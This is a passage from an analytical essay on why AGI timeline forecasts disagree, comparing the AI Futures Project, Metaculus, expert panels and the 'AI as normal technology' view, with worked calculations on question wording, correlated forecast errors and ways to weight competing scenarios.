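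Others changed direction too. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how expectations of early AGI spread through the AI world after the first reasoning models, then swung back even further in the second half of 2025. Cotra's correction from 24 hours to more than 100 may turn out to be a similar overreaction. These few cases can't establish a rule, but they are a reason to be careful with a forecast that has just moved sharply in response to one result. That includes the AI Futures Project's November update, whose largest single source of evidence was METR's report.

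Some practical effects have exceeded forecasts. Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half in 2025, and Kokotajlo underestimated the number of chatbot users. OpenAI's models reached its "high" risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in 2025, which the survey's respondents had given only a 30% chance.

A narrower version of the pattern fits past forecasts better. Forecasters have tended to underestimate results that need only a better model and willing customers, such as test scores, sales and use. They have tended to overestimate developments that also require changes in factories, institutions or public opinion. If that continues, forecasts of what an AI company can automate in its own offices deserve more trust than forecasts of what hospitals or insurers will have automated by the same date. But this version was chosen to fit the known exceptions, so it needs to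 be tested on new forecasts.

Simple methods have done surprisingly well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Extrapolation was little help for MATH in 2021 because researchers had tried few models on the test, so there was hardly any trend to extend.

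Accuracy on short-term questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on long-term ones. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The next set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

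## Why do informed forecasters still disagree?

Forecasters who know this record and follow the same measurements still give dates decades apart. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project are at the early end. About 1,900 people have forecast the arrival of general AI on Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of superforecasters and of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers. The last very large survey of AI researchers was in 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism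 about rapid change, argue that the transformation will be slower.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Event | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody substantially slows development on purpose | probably 2027 |
| Metaculus | mid-to-late 2026 | announcement of a "general AI system" that passes four kinds of test | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
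| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | the same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | machines could fill every occupation | 2116 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | AI transforms the economy | over decades |

### The best case for each date

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's findings at Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7x. They argue that this pace is enough to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, even if it never increases further. When they extended the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line, they got July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertain inputs. They got late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does, and mid-2028 by extending its staff's estimates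 of their own speed. They also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x acceleration. The median arrival date in those simulations was February 2027, or somewhat later if they also had to match a slower pace in May.

The case for the Metaculus date is that forecasters' errors partly cancel out, the site's crowd has a strong record on short, well-defined questions, and it reacts to news faster than a survey. The site's main question on the subject, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of October 2033 in October 2025, so the date moved nearly three years closer in about a year. The middle half of the crowd's probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

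According to Longterm Wiki, the event requires a single system to pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), show skill at robotics, and do well on both a set of exams and a set of coding problems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the robotics test could make this harder than automating remote work. But the definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

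The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a much harder event. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI must outperform a human at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically important non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation where AI falls short could delay the date by years, so it is reasonable to expect a late date even if AI is advancing quickly. The same experts gave, on average, a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did.

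The panel's date of 2050 is also earlier than it should be for comparison with the others, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If AGI does arrive this century, the experts expect it by 2039 with 25% probability, by 2050 with 50% and by 2065 with 75%. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

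Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too slow. In April and May, the median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by 2030. If the present 80% horizon is about seven hours, as METR's November figure suggests, AI is weeks from eight hours on the current trend. The panel expected 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed. This is a reason to think the panel would change its later dates if it were surveyed again, though a forecast about coding tests is weak evidence of when AI will master the last remaining occupation.

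### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" technology to mean something like electricity, which changed nearly everything but took a long time to do so. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate steps that happen at different speeds. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, list some of the "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effect: companies still have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, even when a better model is available.

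They have a good precedent in American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite this research but add that software spreads much faster than electric motors. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its release.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. So he could accept that AI will soon do most of Anthropic's research and still expect accountants to have jobs in 2040.

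In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) wrote in October that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He was joking that the date never gets any closer, not forecasting 2046. His argument comes from a book review he wrote in 2005, which he thinks already answers most of today's claims.

### How wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey asked similar questions about tasks and occupations, but the resulting dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both questions included an instruction to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless interpret the occupations question as including economic deployment, which would justify a later date. Perhaps respondents thought of a list of problems when they read "every task" and of nurses and judges when they read "every occupation".

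A year of news changed the forecasts much less than the wording of the question did. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the same two questions had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. The median for the tasks question moved only 13 years between the surveys.

Nobody had repeated the survey at that scale by early 2026. The newer panel can't show whether researchers have changed their minds, because its estimate of 2050 and the survey's estimate of 2047 came from different people answering different questions, and the panel's question had a condition attached.

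The panel has also had trouble with wording. When it launched in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match for reality. If everyone were sure that 23% of the panel would choose it and the rest would choose something slower, the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of most of the panel choosing the rapid scenario would be zero. Readers pointed this out, and comments on *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for revising the report.

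Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the prediction in a year.

Forecasters who use the same word may be predicting different stages. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

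Forecasters still disagree when the question is clearly defined. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. The median forecast was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

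### Two readings of one chart

In September, Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research and development is done by AI, broken down by level of automation. Lifland and colleagues extended the lines and projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Narayanan concluded from the same chart that AI was far from an intelligence explosion.

He objects that extending the lines skips several steps. People can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it, and automating every task doesn't automate the process that connects them. Even an automated process might not produce faster progress. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to write down, and they would remain the bottleneck. The chart's highest level of automation was still at 0%.

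Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, but they ship software only moderately faster. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode at that point. He also points to science, where individual researchers have become more productive while overall progress has slowed by most measures. AI could worsen this slowdown, because researchers using similar models may end up with similar ideas.

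The AI Futures Project can answer part of this. METR's assessment, published about six weeks after Narayanan's comment, measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is closer to actual progress than a count of automated tasks. If the models are improving about twice as fast, automation has already led to faster progress, at least on well-specified tasks. But the assessment doesn't show that AI can do the work between tasks, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do.

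The case for slow change is weakest inside an AI company, which can use its own models for research without persuading a cautious industry to adopt them. A forecaster could therefore combine the AI Futures Project's date for automated research with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the wider economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that such a middle ground is hard to find because the two sides differ in their worldviews as well as their dates. They also warned that readers who moved towards their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it, since their argument never depended on models being weak. For the same reason, stronger models don't refute it.

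Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, distinguishes the direction of change from its speed and scale. The distinction applies to each claim in the fast view, from self-improvement to a transformed economy. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the direction, but the published dates depend mostly on the speed.

### Allowing for what a model leaves out

In August, the AI Futures Model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and Halstead reduced it to 60%. A small calculation shows what such an adjustment implies. Let *w* be the chance that the model is badly wrong, and suppose that in that case the true probability is only 20%. Then

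$$(1 - w) \times 70\% + w \times 20\% = 60\%$$

and *w* is 20%. Someone who thought the model was as likely to be badly wrong as right would go down to 45%. No data can settle this number, because it stands for mistakes nobody has found yet.

Forecasters usually make these adjustments towards later dates, because an unknown obstacle is easier to imagine than an unknown shortcut. When the group's older model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, Lifland moved his own median to 2030. In August he was glad he had, but the group's November forecast was earlier than even the model's date.

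### Shared evidence and private evidence

Sarma and colleagues take some reassurance from surveys, prediction markets and models all moving towards earlier dates. But the forecasters behind them read the same news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows how closely individuals have moved together. Only one of the forecasters it tracks, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

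Shared evidence makes an average much less accurate than it seems. If each of *n* forecasters has a typical error of *s* years, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then

$$\text{typical error of the average} = s\sqrt{r + \frac{1 - r}{n}}$$

If ten forecasters each have a typical error of four years and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically off by about 1.3 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average is typically off by 3.4 years, which is only slightly better than a single forecast. The AI Futures Project's November estimates have the same weakness, because several of them use data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them all.

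Some of the best evidence is private. Anthropic's redactions mean that METR's staff may have good reasons for their estimate that outsiders can't check. Kokotajlo's August estimate of how much AI speeds up coding also drew partly on an unpublished figure from Ryan Greenblatt. Reasonable outsiders will disagree about how far to trust people who have seen more evidence.

Even if experts agreed, the range of possible dates would still be wide. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. If "variation" means variance, removing the disagreement would narrow the typical spread by only about 30%.

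### Incentives

Leaders of AI companies benefit when investors and recruits believe that powerful AI is close. In October, Anthropic's Jack Clark told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting to expect rapid change. In *Import AI 477*, the newsletter that carried the speech, Clark (2026) wrote that the early stages of the singularity had begun and acknowledged that he was one of the people responsible for it.

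Company leaders also see unreleased models, so ignoring their forecasts would be a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups underestimated progress.

The same company can also have a reason to understate progress. Anthropic's safety commitments include a threshold for automated research, so reporting a large acceleration invites questions about whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic's public risk report in August was more cautious than its private estimate, though this doesn't show that anyone deliberately understated the numbers.

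Independent forecasters also have a stake in their predictions. The AI Futures Project uses its predicted dates to argue for an urgent pause, while Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book for publication in 2027. Being publicly wrong would be awkward for either side. Who chooses to make forecasts also matters, even when everyone is honest. People who expect AI to arrive soon are more likely to study it, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts forecasters who are unusually interested in AI.

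### Mixing three views

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say AI progress could plausibly speed up dramatically, continue at its current rate or level off by 2030. A forecaster who can't rule out any of these has to assign each a probability. The table shows invented but reasonable chances that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will exist by the end of each year.

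| View | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback | 50% | 85% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Steady trend | 2% | 15% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Early plateau | 0% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 12% | 20% | 40% |

The first figure in the fast row is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range of 35% to 65% for the end of 2027. The last figure in the plateau row is close to the overall chances implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

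To combine the views, multiply each probability by its weight and add the results. With weights of 30% for fast feedback, 40% for a steady trend and 30% for a plateau, the chance by the end of 2031 is

$$0.3 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 40\% + 0.3 \times 3\% \approx 45\%$$

The next table estimates the median by drawing straight lines between the years above.

| Fast feedback | Steady trend | Early plateau | Chance by end of 2031 | Median |
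|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 69% | mid-2029 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 55% | spring 2031 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 45% | end of 2032 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 36% | early 2035 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 23% | 2041 |

The forecasters in this table agree on every number in the previous table, but their medians differ by up to 12 years. In the middle of the table, moving only ten percentage points of probability from fast feedback to a plateau delays the median by about two years.

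The medians also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Between the last two rows, the chance by the end of 2031 falls by 13 points, while the median moves by six years. In both rows, the median comes after the fast scenario has either happened or failed. The combined probability rises slowly by then, so a small difference in probability moves the median by years. Forecasters could more easily see how far apart they are by comparing their chances for a fixed year.

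New evidence may not make forecasters agree. Suppose two people start with the 30–40–30 weights and then read METR's report on Anthropic. One trusts the measurement and thinks METR would get such a result 60% of the time if fast feedback is right, 20% if the steady trend is right and 10% if a plateau is coming. Multiplying the old weights by these chances and rescaling the results to total 100% gives new weights of 62%, 28% and 10%, and a median of mid-2029.

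The other reader thinks the benchmarks are unreliable enough to give such a result fairly often in any case, and puts the chances at 40%, 30% and 25%. This reader's new weights are 38%, 38% and 24%, which put the median in autumn 2031. Both readers started with the same forecast and moved it earlier, but they are now two years apart. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how often METR's method shows an acceleration that isn't there, and METR has published only one such assessment so far.
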